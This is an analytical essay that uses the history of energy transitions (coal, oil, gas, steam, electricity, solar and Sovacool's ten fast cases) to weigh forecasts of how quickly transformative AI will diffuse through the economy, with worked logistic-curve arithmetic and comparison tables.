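# What the speed of past energy transitions suggests about how fast transformative AI will spread

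## What are energy transitions, and why compare AI with them?

An energy transition is a change in a whole energy system, such as the move from wood, water, wind and muscle to coal and steam. Coal, oil, natural gas and electricity each took decades to reach a large share of use, and several writers treat that record as a guide to how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy. Jason Crawford, an essayist on the history of technology, makes this argument in Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024). Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to use engines widely, steamships and locomotives arrived after about a hundred, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Newcomen's engine. Electric motors needed about fifty years to transform factory production.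 Crawford expects AI to drive a lot of growth, and thinks sustained growth of 10% a year or more is "not-crazy", but guesses that the "intelligence transition will take decades".

Vaclav Smil, a scholar of energy history, reasons similarly. According to *Vaclav Smil*, Fundación Bankinter's summary of a 2026 webinar, he holds that the energy system changes only over decades and that AI's expansion has to fit within it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck drawn from joint work with Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan also places AI's transformative effects "over decades" (both are computer scientists at Princeton). Other forecasters reject the inference. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that people can fit AI into their work about as easily as a lawyer consults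 a paralegal.

### What counts as a transition

The definition of an energy transition as a change of system comes from Grubler, Wilson and Nemet's 2016 paper *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, part of a dispute over how quickly energy systems can change. They call a transition "grand" when it involves many fuels, sectors and uses at once. They use "substitution" for replacing one fuel or device with another while leaving the surrounding infrastructure largely undisturbed. The rise of steam was a grand transition. When railways replaced steam locomotives with newer ones on the same track, that was a substitution, and it went much faster. Steam's rise depended on a new prime mover, a machine that turns an energy source into motion. Petrol engines and turbines are also prime movers.

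Smil's definition is looser. Penn State's course page *Energy Transitions* quotes a 2010 version, which defines a transition as the time between the introduction of a new primary energy source and its rise to a "substantial share of the overall market". Two people could apply it correctly and report durations decades apart, because it doesn't say how large a "substantial" share is and the date of introduction is often debatable.

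It also matters whether one counts shares or amounts. By share, coal overtook wood and other plant fuels in the late nineteenth century. By amount, Smil says that no global energy transition has ever happened, because the world burns more coal, oil and gas than ever before and has added solar and wind on top. Both statements are correct. Similarly, Crawford's history describes how the spread of railways at first increased the number of draft horses, because trains carried goods between towns but horses still had to haul them from the station. So a rise in the number of people in some occupation during the 2020s is, by itself, poor evidence that AI is failing to spread there.

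AI is comparable with coal or electricity only if it is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors using it. Grubler and colleagues link grand energy transitions to such technologies, giving steam engines and electricity as examples. If AI turns out to be useful mainly as a replacement for a few existing tools, its spread would be closer to a substitution, and the long timescales of coal and steam would be the wrong comparison.

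In AI forecasting, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Takeoff means either the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or the period in which its economic effects become very large. Crawford writes about economic effects, while the AI Futures Project writes mostly about ability. In 2025, it expected AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. That loop could in principle run inside a few laboratories while most firms had barely changed, so a slow spread through the economy would not by itself refute the forecast.

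### Four clocks

Arguments about the speed of AI often go wrong because the two sides are timing different things. Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, each with its own example and measure. Crawford's cases from steam and electricity fit the same stages.

| Clock | What it times | Steam and electricity | AI, in Narayanan's examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
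| Invention | A method first works | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Large language models | Benchmarks, meaning standard tests of ability |
| Products | Engineers make the method usable for particular jobs | Engines that turn a shaft smoothly; engines light enough for a locomotive | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users |
| Adoption | People and firms start to use the products | Factories install engines | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Surveys |
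| Reorganisation | Firms, skills, laws and habits change to suit the technology | Factories give each machine its own motor and change the floor plan | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics |

Diffusion has two meanings here. Grubler and colleagues use it to mean adoption over time by the people, firms or places that could adopt a technology. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, uses it only for changes to processes, organisations, laws and norms, which is the reorganisation clock. One person can therefore say that AI is diffusing at record speed and another that diffusion has hardly begun, and both can be right.

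Narayanan and Kapoor draw a related distinction between deployment and diffusion in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A company can now deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but they argue that diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Their example, from September 2025, is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which do extra computation before answering. Almost a year after these models were released, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

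Crawford's two main examples, steam and the electric motor, were slow on different clocks. Steam was slow mostly on the products clock. Newcomen's engine produced a back-and-forth motion that could work a pump but not drive a mill. It also used so much fuel that it was economical only where coal was cheap, and it was as big as a shed. Engineers solved these problems one at a time over more than a century, but steam engines never became light enough for most farms, which mechanised only with the petrol tractor. The electric motor became a usable product much sooner in its development. It was slow on the reorganisation clock, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around it.

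In October 2024 Crawford wrote that AI had little memory, could barely plan or check facts, and had made only early progress in using a browser or other tools. By late 2026 AI agents routinely plan, browse and run other software, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI developers made in about two years the kind of improvements that took steam engineers generations. This weakens the comparison with steam but leaves the comparison with electricity mostly unaffected, since that one never depended on the machine working poorly.

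### The logistic curve and turnover time

For the adoption clock there is a standard piece of mathematics. When researchers plot the share of users, or of a market, that a successful technology holds over time, they usually find an S-shape: a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. The simplest formula with that shape is the logistic curve:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is the year, t0 is the year the share reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. The odds, meaning the share that has switched divided by the share that has not, equal exp(k(t − t0)), so their logarithm rises in a straight line with slope k.

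The straight line makes the fit easy to check by eye. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) applied this test to the shift in the United States from traditional energy (firewood, wind, water and animal feed) to fossil fuels, hydropower and nuclear power. The points stayed close to a line for more than 130 years, and the newer sources took over 80 years to grow from a 1% share to 50%. The line describes the past well, but the method has been worse at forecasting. Nakicenovic extended the fitted curves for several competing fuels and projected that natural gas would be the dominant American energy source after the 1980s, but oil still led at the end of the century.

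The usual summary of speed is the turnover time, written Δt: the years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. At 10% the odds are 1/9, and at 90% they are 9, so they have to grow 81-fold. Since they grow at rate k, this takes

Δt = ln(81) / k ≈ 4.4 / k

Going from 1% to 50% takes about as long as Δt, the time from 10% to 90%. The odds rise from 1/99 to 1, a 99-fold increase, which takes ln(99)/k, or about 4.6/k. Grubler and colleagues treat the two intervals as identical, which is off by less than 5%. This makes it easier to compare histories of energy, which often report the time from 1% to 50%, with studies of consumer goods, which often report Δt.

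Turnover time can also be converted into a growth rate. At any moment the share grows at a rate of k × (1 − share), which is close to k while the share is small. If Δt is 50 years, roughly the scale of a large energy transition, k is about 0.088, so the share initially grows at about 9% a year and doubles every eight years. At the midpoint, where the curve is steepest, the technology gains about two percentage points of the market each year. If Δt is 10 years, early growth is about 44% a year, the share doubles every 19 months, and the gain at the midpoint is 11 points a year. These are continuous rates, so 44% compounds to about 55% over twelve months.

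A new technology's early growth can be measured long before adoption slows. One obstacle to reading Δt straight from that growth is the saturation level, or ceiling, at which adoption stops rising. The formula as written assumes that everyone eventually adopts. If the ceiling is lower, the same curve describes adoption as a share of that ceiling, but early data give very little indication of where the ceiling is. For example, if 1% of firms use a tool and use is growing by a little over 40% a year, adoption could level off at 20% of firms or at 80%. At that stage, the growth rates on the two paths differ by only a couple of percentage points.

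Differing start and end points also cause confusion. Benjamin Sovacool, the energy-policy scholar to whom Grubler and colleagues were replying, had collected ten rapid transitions and counted each as complete at 25% of the market, where earlier historians had used 50%. Grubler and colleagues say this halved the durations. On a logistic curve, that is exactly right if the count begins at 10% of the market. But they say Sovacool's examples start at 1%, and from there the lower endpoint shortens the durations by only about a quarter. Their objection still holds, but the effect is smaller than they claim.

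Crawford's dates have the opposite bias because they start from the first machine. They include the formative phase, the early years of trial and improvement before a technology begins to spread widely, which Δt leaves out. The two centuries from Newcomen to the horse-drawn plough is accurate for steam, but it isn't comparable to a Δt for smartphones or chatbots.

### Stocks and flows

Two people can get very different speeds for the same technology, even with the same curve and thresholds, if one measures stock and the other measures flow. A stock measure counts everything in use, such as all the cars on the road. A flow measure counts only what people add or use in a period, such as this year's car sales.

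Grubler and colleagues illustrate the gap between new cars and the whole fleet with catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, using figures from Nakicenovic. After US regulation required converters, practically every new car had one in less than a year. The fleet took about ten years to reach 80% and about twenty to reach 98%, because older cars stayed in use until they wore out. If owners replace a constant fraction of the fleet each year, reaching 80% after ten years implies that they replace about 15% a year. The same rate gives 96% after twenty years, close to the actual figure.

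Brazil's flexfuel cars, which run on petrol or ethanol, show how much measures of a transition can differ. They made up about 90% of new car sales in 2009. By 2010 they were 40% of registered cars, and domestically produced ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Sovacool had classed this as a fast transition based on the sales figure.

The same choice comes up with AI. It can appear to be at quite different stages of the curve depending on whether we count accounts opened, people who used a tool last week, or the share of working hours spent with it, even if all three figures are accurate. A fair comparison with coal or electricity has to use a similar measure for each technology, which usually means measuring how much work people do with AI and putting less weight on how many have tried it.

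### What a comparison can support

Energy history can give a forecaster a base rate, meaning the usual outcome in similar past cases, as a starting estimate before considering what is special about AI. This base rate is rough because there have been only a few grand transitions. Grubler and colleagues also repeat a warning from Everett Rogers, a pioneer of diffusion research, that scholars mostly study innovations that succeeded. Durations for coal and electricity therefore apply only to technologies that eventually take over, and can't be used to estimate how likely a technology is to do so.

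Crawford's estimate extends a trend rather than simply copying the energy durations. In that trend, farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so AI should take decades. The trend rests on two observed cases, and "decades" covers a wide range. A Δt of 20 years would mean early growth of about 22% a year, and a Δt of 80 years about 5.5%. A business or a government would prepare very differently for those two rates.

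Past transitions also suggest causes of delay to look for in AI, and these are probably more useful than the average duration. Catalytic converters spread through the fleet slowly because cars last a long time. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it for every user overnight, so chatbots don't face this delay, although robots and data centres could. Factories gained from electricity slowly because their owners had to redesign them, and offices may well need redesigning to gain from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends heavily on such delays.

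The record of past energy transitions cannot prove that the same causes will determine how fast AI spreads. An electric motor could not design the new factory layout needed to make good use of it. Sufficiently capable AI might do some of the equivalent work, but the dates of past transitions are not evidence of whether it can.

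## How long did past energy transitions take?

Vaclav Smil's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* (Scientific American, 2014) tracks energy transitions for the whole world. Many accounts of slow energy transitions take their numbers from Smil second-hand, often without making clear whether a number covers one country or the world. He measures a fuel's share of all the fuel people burn, including wood, charcoal and straw. He starts counting when the share reaches 5% and notes the year it passes each later mark.

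### Coal, oil, gas and nuclear power

By that count, coal reached 5% of the world's fuel in about 1840, 25% in 1875 and 50% in 1900, so it took 35 years to go from 5% to 25% and 60 to reach half. Oil reached 5% in 1915 and took about 40 years to reach 25%. Natural gas reached 5% in about 1930 and took about 55. Smil concludes that a new source takes "two to three generations", or 50 to 75 years, to capture a large share of the world market, though he grants that three cases can't determine how fast the next transition will be.

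Under the logistic formula, a turnover time is about 2.4 times as long as a rise from 5% to 25%, which gives roughly 83 years for coal, 95 for oil and 131 for gas. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, cite a similar estimate by Arnulf Grubler of 80 to 130 years for world primary energy, meaning energy as it comes from nature, before conversion into electricity or petrol. My conversion assumes that each fuel would eventually take the whole market, but none did. Coal peaked at about 55% in the 1910s, and its turnover time falls to about 73 years when measured against that ceiling.

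The best-known figures for oil are that it took about 50 years from the start of commercial production in the 1860s to reach 10% of the global primary energy market, then 30 more to reach 25%. Smil gives these figures in a passage reprinted in Energy Skeptic's *A transition from fossil fuels to renewables could take a century*. Sovacool's *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016) repeats them in a sentence that begins with the United States and ends with the global market, so a reader could easily take them for American figures. The Penn State course page gives the same figures without saying what the percentages are shares of.

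The pair also conflicts with Smil's own series. Counting from the 1860s, it puts oil at 10% of world energy in the 1910s and 25% in the 1940s, but in the series oil reaches only 5% in 1915 and 25% in about 1955. In a later passage, which appears in Energy Skeptic's *Vaclav Smil on why there will be no energy transition*, Smil says oil passed 25% of fossil fuels alone in the late 1950s. Oil must have passed a quarter of all energy, a larger total, after that, which would push the world date into the 1960s. That fits Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* (2016), which credits Smil with a figure of about 23% for 1965. The date is uncertain by about twenty years, but in every version oil took about 80 years or more from its first commercial wells to reach a quarter of world energy.

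Energy transitions look slower in world data than in national data partly because countries started at different times. Smil says fossil fuels overtook wood and charcoal in France in 1875, in the United States in 1885, in Japan in 1901, in the Soviet Union in 1930, in China in 1965 and in India in the late 1970s. Combining national curves that start up to a century apart produces a flatter curve than most of the countries followed. This is Carbon Commentary's first objection to Smil, and American coal modestly supports it. By Sovacool's account, coal went from 5% to 25% of US energy in 26 years, nine years faster than in the world as a whole, but it had taken 103 years to reach 5%.

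The measured length of an energy transition depends on the total used to calculate the share. Sovacool says nuclear power took 38 years to reach a 20% share, in 1995. He must mean a share of American electricity, because nuclear power has never supplied close to a fifth of all the energy the United States uses. He says it had reached only about 5% of world energy.

### Engines and the years before take-off

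Choosing a start date is even harder for machines than for fuels. Sovacool's summary of Smil dates steam engines from the 1770s, when James Watt's improved engine appeared, and their takeoff from the 1800s, perhaps thirty years later. Jason Crawford counts from Newcomen's engine of 1712, which makes the wait about ninety years. Smil dates the petrol engine from the work of the German engineers Benz, Maybach and Daimler in the mid-1880s, and says it reached widespread use in the United States only in the 1920s, about forty years later, and later still in Europe and Japan.

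Bento and Wilson tried to measure this early period, the formative phase, in the same way for 16 energy technologies. They counted from when a technology first went on sale in a continuing series, which excludes one-off prototypes, to when 2.5% of potential adopters had it. They measured each technology in the market where it first caught on, such as the United States for cars and Denmark for wind power. The formative phase lasted 22 years on average, with a median of 20, and ranged from 4 years for a process used in oil refineries to 85 for stationary steam engines. Without steam engines, the average is about 18 years.

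Those are their central estimates, and the average rose to 75 years when they took the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end. Electric bicycles show why the gap is so wide. Inventors built them in the 1890s, but continuous production began in China almost a century later. All 16 technologies reached a mass market, so the sample has the bias towards successes that Rogers warned of.

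Crawford thinks each great transition has been faster than the one before. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases in more recent technologies, although they cite other research finding that consumer products introduced after the Second World War took off sooner. The clearest pattern they found was that technologies that fit into existing infrastructure, as wind turbines did with the electricity grid, get through their formative phase faster.

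The economist Roger Fouquet covers the longest period. *The slow search for solutions* reviews the shift from traditional energy to fossil fuels between 1500 and 1920, by sector and service. Fouquet (2011) makes clear that the cases are British. On average, the whole innovation chain took more than a hundred years and the diffusion phase nearly fifty. Sovacool describes this as more than a hundred years of innovation followed by about fifty of diffusion, or roughly 150 in total, but Fouquet's phrase "the whole innovation chain" suggests that the hundred years include the diffusion phase.

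Transition times vary widely around Fouquet's averages. Chatham House, citing his work, reports that home heating in Britain took more than 200 years to move from wood to coal. The fastest single-sector change he describes in *Historical energy transitions* took thirty. A turnover time of around fifty years therefore suits one sector in one country but is too short for the world's energy supply.

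| Fuel or machine | Place | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | World | 5% of all fuel, about 1840 | 25%, then 50% | 35, then 25 more | Scientific American |
| Oil | World | 5% of all fuel, 1915 | 25% | About 40 | Scientific American |
| Oil | World | First commercial production, 1860s | 10% of primary energy, then 25% | About 50, then 30 more | Energy Skeptic |
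| Natural gas | World | 5% of all fuel, about 1930 | 25% | About 55 | Scientific American |
| Coal | United States | 5% of national energy | 25% | 26 | Sovacool |
| Nuclear power | United States | 1957 | 20% of electricity, 1995 | 38 | Sovacool |
| Petrol engine | United States | Mid-1880s | Widespread use, 1920s | About 40 | Sovacool |
| Stationary steam engine | First market | First continuing sales | 2.5% of potential adopters | 85 | Bento and Wilson |
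| Car | United States | First continuing sales | 2.5% of potential adopters | 23 | Bento and Wilson |
| Nuclear power plant | First market | First continuing sales | 2.5% of potential adopters | 13 | Bento and Wilson |
| Fossil fuels, average of many sectors | United Kingdom, 1500 to 1920 | Start of innovation | End of diffusion | Over 100, of which diffusion nearly 50 | Fouquet |

### Fast growth up to 1% of world energy

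Smil starts timing a transition when a fuel reaches a 5% share, by which point it is already a large industry. Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, both then at the oil company Shell, looked at the earlier stage in *No quick switch to low-carbon energy* (2009). They found that new energy sources in the twentieth century grew about 26% a year, or tenfold per decade, for roughly two decades, which is about a hundredfold in total. Once a source supplied about 1% of the world's energy, its growth slowed from exponential to roughly linear, with a similar amount added each year, and its share eventually settled.

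In energy, early growth rates have overstated the eventual speed of transitions by a factor of four or more. On a logistic curve, growth of 26% a year implies a turnover time of about 19 years, but the world's main fuels have had turnover times of around 80 to 130 years. Oil's share of the world's fuel grew by an average of only 4% a year as it rose from 5% to 25%. A simple logistic curve would slow that early only if its ceiling were very low, and oil went on to supply far more than 1% of the world's fuel. Whether AI's early growth overstates its speed in the same way depends on what slowed the fuels down.

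Solar power has followed the first half of the pattern almost exactly, but its growth has not yet become linear. Output grew tenfold between 2015 and 2025, or 26% a year, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember reported in Beyond Nuclear's *Bye bye nukes, hello solar*. PV Tech's *Record breaking solar generation in 2025* cites Ember's figure of 2,778 terawatt-hours for 2025. That is 10 exajoules, a little under 2% of a world energy supply of roughly 600 exajoules. By the same arithmetic, solar passed 1% in about 2023. If growth had been linear from then on, solar would have added about 331 terawatt-hours a year, as it did in 2023. Instead it added 479 in 2024 and 636 in 2025, increases of 29% and 30%.

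Two years is a short test, but another way of counting gives a longer one. Some statisticians credit solar with the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which makes its contribution about two and a half times as large. On that basis, solar passed 1% in about 2019 and has kept growing by more than 25% a year since. Wind's growth looks more like that of the older sources. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*, using data from the Energy Institute, an industry body, puts the combined growth of wind and solar at 18.3% in 2025. The two were about the same size, so if solar grew by 30%, wind must have grown by less than 10%.

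Even so, solar is far from the 5% share at which Smil starts timing a transition. Fossil fuels supplied a record low of 86.2% of the world's energy in 2025, but Smil, who counted slightly differently, put their share at 87% in 2012.

### Has a transition ever happened?

All the durations so far are based on energy sources' shares. Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, a historian of science, thinks this has misled people into seeing transitions that never took place. In CNRS News' *The myth of energy transition* (2025), an interview about his book *More and More and More*, he says that each new energy source was added on top of the old ones. The world burns twice as much firewood as it did in 1960. Fressoz writes in *There has never been a true 'transition' away from coal, oil – or even wood* that wood gave the world twice as much energy as nuclear power in 2024. Smil's *Energy and Civilization* (2017)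 puts coal output at 10 million tonnes in 1810, a billion in 1910 and almost eight billion in 2015.

Fressoz argues that old fuels survived and that new ones created demand for them. In the early twentieth century, British coal mines used between 3 and 4.5 million cubic metres of timber a year to hold up tunnel roofs. A century earlier, the whole country had burned about 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood a year. Oil use in turn required coal to make the steel and cement for cars, roads and drilling rigs.

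He traces the mistake partly to how researchers draw their graphs. *The Accumulation of Energies* (Bickhardt, 2025) summarises this part of the book: the physicist Cesare Marchetti and his institute in Austria replaced stacked curves of total energy use with curves of relative shares, which make the history look like a series of substitutions. Nakicenovic's straight lines, which fit so well for 130 years, follow this approach. They are accurate but leave out the growth in total energy use.

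The amount of a fuel burned equals its share of energy use times total energy use, so its growth rate is roughly the share's growth rate plus the total's. World energy demand rose about tenfold over the last century, or about 2.3% a year, according to New Energy World, the Energy Institute's magazine. A fuel's share could therefore shrink by 2.3% a year, halving every thirty years, without the world burning any less of it. Coal's share has roughly halved since the 1910s, while the amount burned has grown several-fold.

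Fressoz's critics accept most of the totals but dispute what they imply. Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* attributes the growth to industrialisation and to a population that has grown more than eightfold since 1800, and expects both to slow down or stop. It also finds counterexamples in Fressoz's own book. Mines had mostly replaced wooden props with metal ones by the middle of the twentieth century, and tractors freed about 35 million hectares in the United States that had grown feed for working animals. Nafeez Ahmed, in *The Delusion of "No Energy Transition"*, objects that world totals hide real and rapid transitions in many places. Smil's figures include one such case in the United States, where coal use fell by 20% between 2001 and 2012 while natural gas use rose by 14%.

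I think Fressoz is right about the world's raw materials, and his point is crucial for climate policy because the effect on the atmosphere depends on how many tonnes of coal are burned, not on coal's share of energy. His point is much weaker as a claim that new technology doesn't replace old technology. He accepts that diesel engines replaced steam engines in the 1920s and 1930s and that electric light made kerosene lamps obsolete. Replacement is clear in a particular job, such as lighting a room or pulling a train, but it tends to disappear in world totals because people find new uses for materials the old job no longer needs. His objection also doesn't change Smil's durations, which measure how long a new energy source took to become important, regardless of what happened to the old ones.

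The latest figures still support both sides. Coal use reached a record 166 exajoules in 2025, and the International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that use of every major fuel grew, although solar accounted for more than a quarter of the total increase. In electricity, growth in clean power caused fossil-fuel generation to fall for the first time, according to Ember's data in Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*.

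### Horses, railways and human work

The same difference between shares and amounts matters for whether AI will replace people's work or add to it. Horses are the clearest example. In an essay for Roots of Progress, Crawford quotes an 1860 American agricultural census that reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" and stated that railways tended to raise both their number and their value. Horses' share of all transport was almost certainly falling, but total transport grew so quickly that demand for horses still rose.

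Andy Jones says in *Horses*, a very short talk about AI, that engines improved steadily for two centuries, that horses "didn't notice" for the first 120 years, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The decline was slower than that. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by roughly 60% between 1930 and 1950, and the drop of nearly 90% took from about 1920 to 1960. That was still quick, given that engines had done horses no harm for the previous two centuries.

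A steady advance can have this delayed effect because each further gain in AI's share of the work requires a larger increase in total work to offset it. If AI does half the work in an occupation, the total has to double for people to keep as much work as before. If it does 80%, the total has to grow fivefold, and at 95% it has to grow twentyfold. Rising demand can easily make up for the early gains, but it can hardly make up for the last few. Horses went through the whole sequence once tractors and lorries could do the farm work and short trips that railways had left to them.

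So a growing number of programmers or translators wouldn't show that their jobs were safe. One would also need to know what share of the work AI does and how fast the total amount of work is growing. A chart in Conffab's *Horses* (2025), which reproduces Jones's text, gives a small example of both. It counts technical questions answered each month at the AI company Anthropic. Answers from AI rose sharply from October 2024 and overtook answers from people by early 2025, but answers from people declined only gradually. Much of what AI did there at that stage seems to have been extra work, answering questions that people wouldn't otherwise have asked a colleague.

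Horses no longer needed on farms had no other work to move to, but people can take up work that AI does badly, for as long as there is enough of it.

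## Why were some energy transitions much faster than others?

Britain took more than two hundred years to switch its home heating from wood to coal, while Indonesia switched most of its households from kerosene stoves to gas in about three. In 2016, researchers debated how much the fast cases should change our picture of the slow ones. Sovacool listed ten transitions that together affected almost a billion people. Nine of them took between 1 and 16 years to go from 1% to 25% of a market, and the tenth was the end of coal power in Ontario, Canada. Grubler and colleagues replied that most of the ten were a different kind of change from the rise of coal or oil, and gave reasons why such changes happen quickly. Forecasters can check whether those reasons apply to a new technology long before they can measure how fast it spreads.

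### Ten fast transitions

Half of Sovacool's cases concern devices. Indonesia's government gave each household a stove, a hose, a regulator and a small cylinder of liquefied petroleum gas with the first fill free. It also cut the kerosene subsidy and built terminals to distribute the gas. The number of gas stoves rose from 3 million in 2007 to 43.3 million in 2009, enough for two-thirds of Indonesian households. A Chinese programme installed 185 million fuel-saving cookstoves in rural homes between 1983 and 1998. Swedish officials tested and bulk-bought electronic ballasts, which control the current in fluorescent lamps. The ballasts' market share in commercial buildings rose from about 10% in 1996 to almost 70% in 2000. Air conditioning spread in the United States with little government help after a cheap window unit came on sale in 1947. The fifth device case is Brazil's flexfuel cars.

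The other five are changes in a country's or province's energy supply. Oil went from almost nothing to more than 90% of Kuwait's energy between 1946 and 1950. The Netherlands found a giant gas field at Groningen in 1959, and by 1971 gas supplied half the country's energy. Meanwhile, the Dutch government shut the Limburg coal mines, which eliminated some 75,000 jobs, and paid for retraining and new industries. After the 1970s oil crisis, France built 56 nuclear reactors in fifteen years, using standard designs and a single state-owned utility. Denmark's power stations went from 90% oil to 95% coal in five years. Ontario cut coal from 25% of its electricity in 2003 to zero in 2014.

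Two of these entries need caveats. Sovacool lists Denmark's move to combined heat and power (power stations that also sell their waste heat) as a three-year transition, but the change that took a few years was the switch from oil to coal. Combined heat and power took forty years to grow from a trivial amount in 1970 to 61% of Danish electricity in 2010. He gives 11 years for France, but his dates, 1974 to 1982, span only eight.

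### Testing the critics' correction

Grubler and colleagues dropped Brazil from Sovacool's cases because he had measured its transition by sales, which are a flow, and Kuwait because it was so small. They then doubled the remaining durations, because Sovacool had measured the time to reach 25% of the market rather than the usual 50%. This gave a turnover time (Δt) of 6 to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 years for western European countries moving away from coal and steam in the twentieth century.

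Doubling is wrong on the logistic curve that they themselves use. The time a technology takes to go from share a to share b on that curve is

years = [L(b) − L(a)] / k, where L(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

L is −4.60 at a share of 1%, −1.10 at 25% and 0 at 50%. So

1% to 25% takes 3.50 / k
1% to 50% takes 4.60 / k

and the ratio is 4.60 / 3.50, or about 1.31. With the proper factor his cases took about 4 to 21 years, so the error made the fast transitions look slower than they were, which helped the critics' argument.

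Several of Sovacool's case histories contain enough figures to work out when the technology passed the halfway mark, which allows a check that doesn't depend on any curve.

| Case | Years from 1% to 25%, in Sovacool's list | Doubled | Multiplied by 1.31 | Years to reach half, worked out from his case histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, lamp ballasts | 7 | 14 | 9 | About 8 |
| China, cookstoves | 8 | 16 | 11 | About 8 |
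| Indonesia, gas stoves | 3 | 6 | 4 | Under 3 |
| United States, air conditioning | 16 | 32 | 21 | About 26 |
| Netherlands, natural gas | 10 | 20 | 13 | 12 |
| France, nuclear electricity | 11 | 22 | 14 | Not clear |
| Denmark, oil to coal | 3 | 6 | 4 | Under 5 |

Doubling gives too high a figure in every case that can be checked. The factor of 1.31 does better, though its result for air conditioning is too low. The last column is rough because the Swedish figure is interpolated, the American one covers only single-family homes, and the Chinese one is calculated as if no stove wore out. The Chinese figures also imply that improved stoves reached a quarter of rural homes by about 1986, so Sovacool's figure of 8 years looks more like the time they took to reach half.

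Sovacool's evidence still supports a narrower claim, that large changes in energy use can happen within a decade or two, even in big countries. The critics' point about small markets applies to Kuwait and Denmark, but the Chinese and Indonesian programmes reached hundreds of millions of people.

The critics are right that these cases don't show how fast a grand transition can go. American oil is a fairer comparison. It grew from 2.4% of US energy in 1900 to 24% in 1925, which Sovacool himself cites as quick. If growth followed a logistic curve at that pace, oil would have taken about 34 years to go from 1% to 25%, twice as long as the slowest of his nine cases. The 1900–1925 period also leaves out the forty years after the first commercial well.

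Most of the ten also started with a technology that already worked in other countries. Air conditioning is the clearest exception, since the United States pioneered it, and it was the slowest of the nine. It took 61 years to reach a quarter of American homes, counting from Willis Carrier's first modern system in 1902.

Sovacool picked his cases because they were fast, so they can show that such speeds are possible but not how common they are. India has run many programmes to change household cooking fuels, but Grubler and colleagues note that no change like China's or Indonesia's had followed. Sovacool also concedes that a transition's speed sometimes depends less on what happened than on what one counts and when. He says Brazil's flexfuel transition could have taken one year or more than eighty, depending on the starting date.

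### How much has to change at once

The critics' main explanation is technical complexity, meaning the number of connected things that have to change together. Their best evidence comes from transport in the United States and the Soviet Union. Each figure is a turnover time, and the midpoint is the year the change was half complete.

| What changed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| One machine on an existing network: replacing steam locomotives | 12 years (midpoint 1950) | 13 years (1960) |
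| An upgrade to an existing network: treated wooden sleepers in the US, electrified track in the USSR | 26 years (1923) | 27 years (1965) |
| A new network: the railways | 54 years (1858) | 37 years (1890), then 44 years for a second wave (1949) |
| All transport networks together | 80 years (1950) | 80 years (1980) |

A single railway can decide to replace its steam locomotives with diesel ones, and it already has the track, stations and customers. Building a railway requires land, track, bridges, signals, finance and new laws, and most of these are worth little until the others are in place. The American rail network grew from 10% to 90% of its final length between about 1831 and 1885. The figures build on *Dynamics of Energy Technologies and Global Change* (Grubler, Nakicenovic and Victor, 1999), which concluded that long-lived parts of interlocking networks take the longest to spread,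 and that the network can keep out even a superior competitor.

The two countries had very different governments and economies, so the similar timings suggest that central planning does little to speed up the building of a network. This evidence is only suggestive, because each rung has just one or two examples per country and the two upgrades are different kinds of work. The locomotive figures also measure a flow, the share of freight hauled. Railways probably put new engines on their busiest lines first, so the fleet may have changed more slowly.

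A technology's position in this hierarchy depends on the job it does. Cars replaced horses in the United States with a turnover time of 12 years, about the same as for locomotives, because the first cars could use existing roads. But cars were the slowest of all the energy technologies that *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared by size and speed, because their full spread involved new roads and a different layout of towns. AI is likely to split the same way, with apps on phones people already own near the bottom of the hierarchy and the data centres behind them nearer the top.

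Complexity also produces lock-in, where existing equipment, skills, rules and habits make it hard to switch even when something better exists. The countries that adopted a technology first and most thoroughly tend to be the last to leave it. England pioneered coal and steam, and phased them out later and more slowly than southern European countries that had relied on them less. Similarly, nineteenth-century English textile mills kept their existing machines while American mills quickly adopted newer ones.

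### Large markets and late starters

Bigger markets take longer. Grubler and colleagues found that, in the countries that pioneered them, technologies that ended up with a larger share of the energy system had longer turnover times. This is partly because a large market includes more people who resist change, and partly because it needs more supporting infrastructure and action from more regulators. The finding is hard to use in a forecast because the study's measure of market size is the saturation level, which nobody knows in advance. Still, it is a reason not to expect a technology to reach most of the economy as quickly as it reached its first niche.

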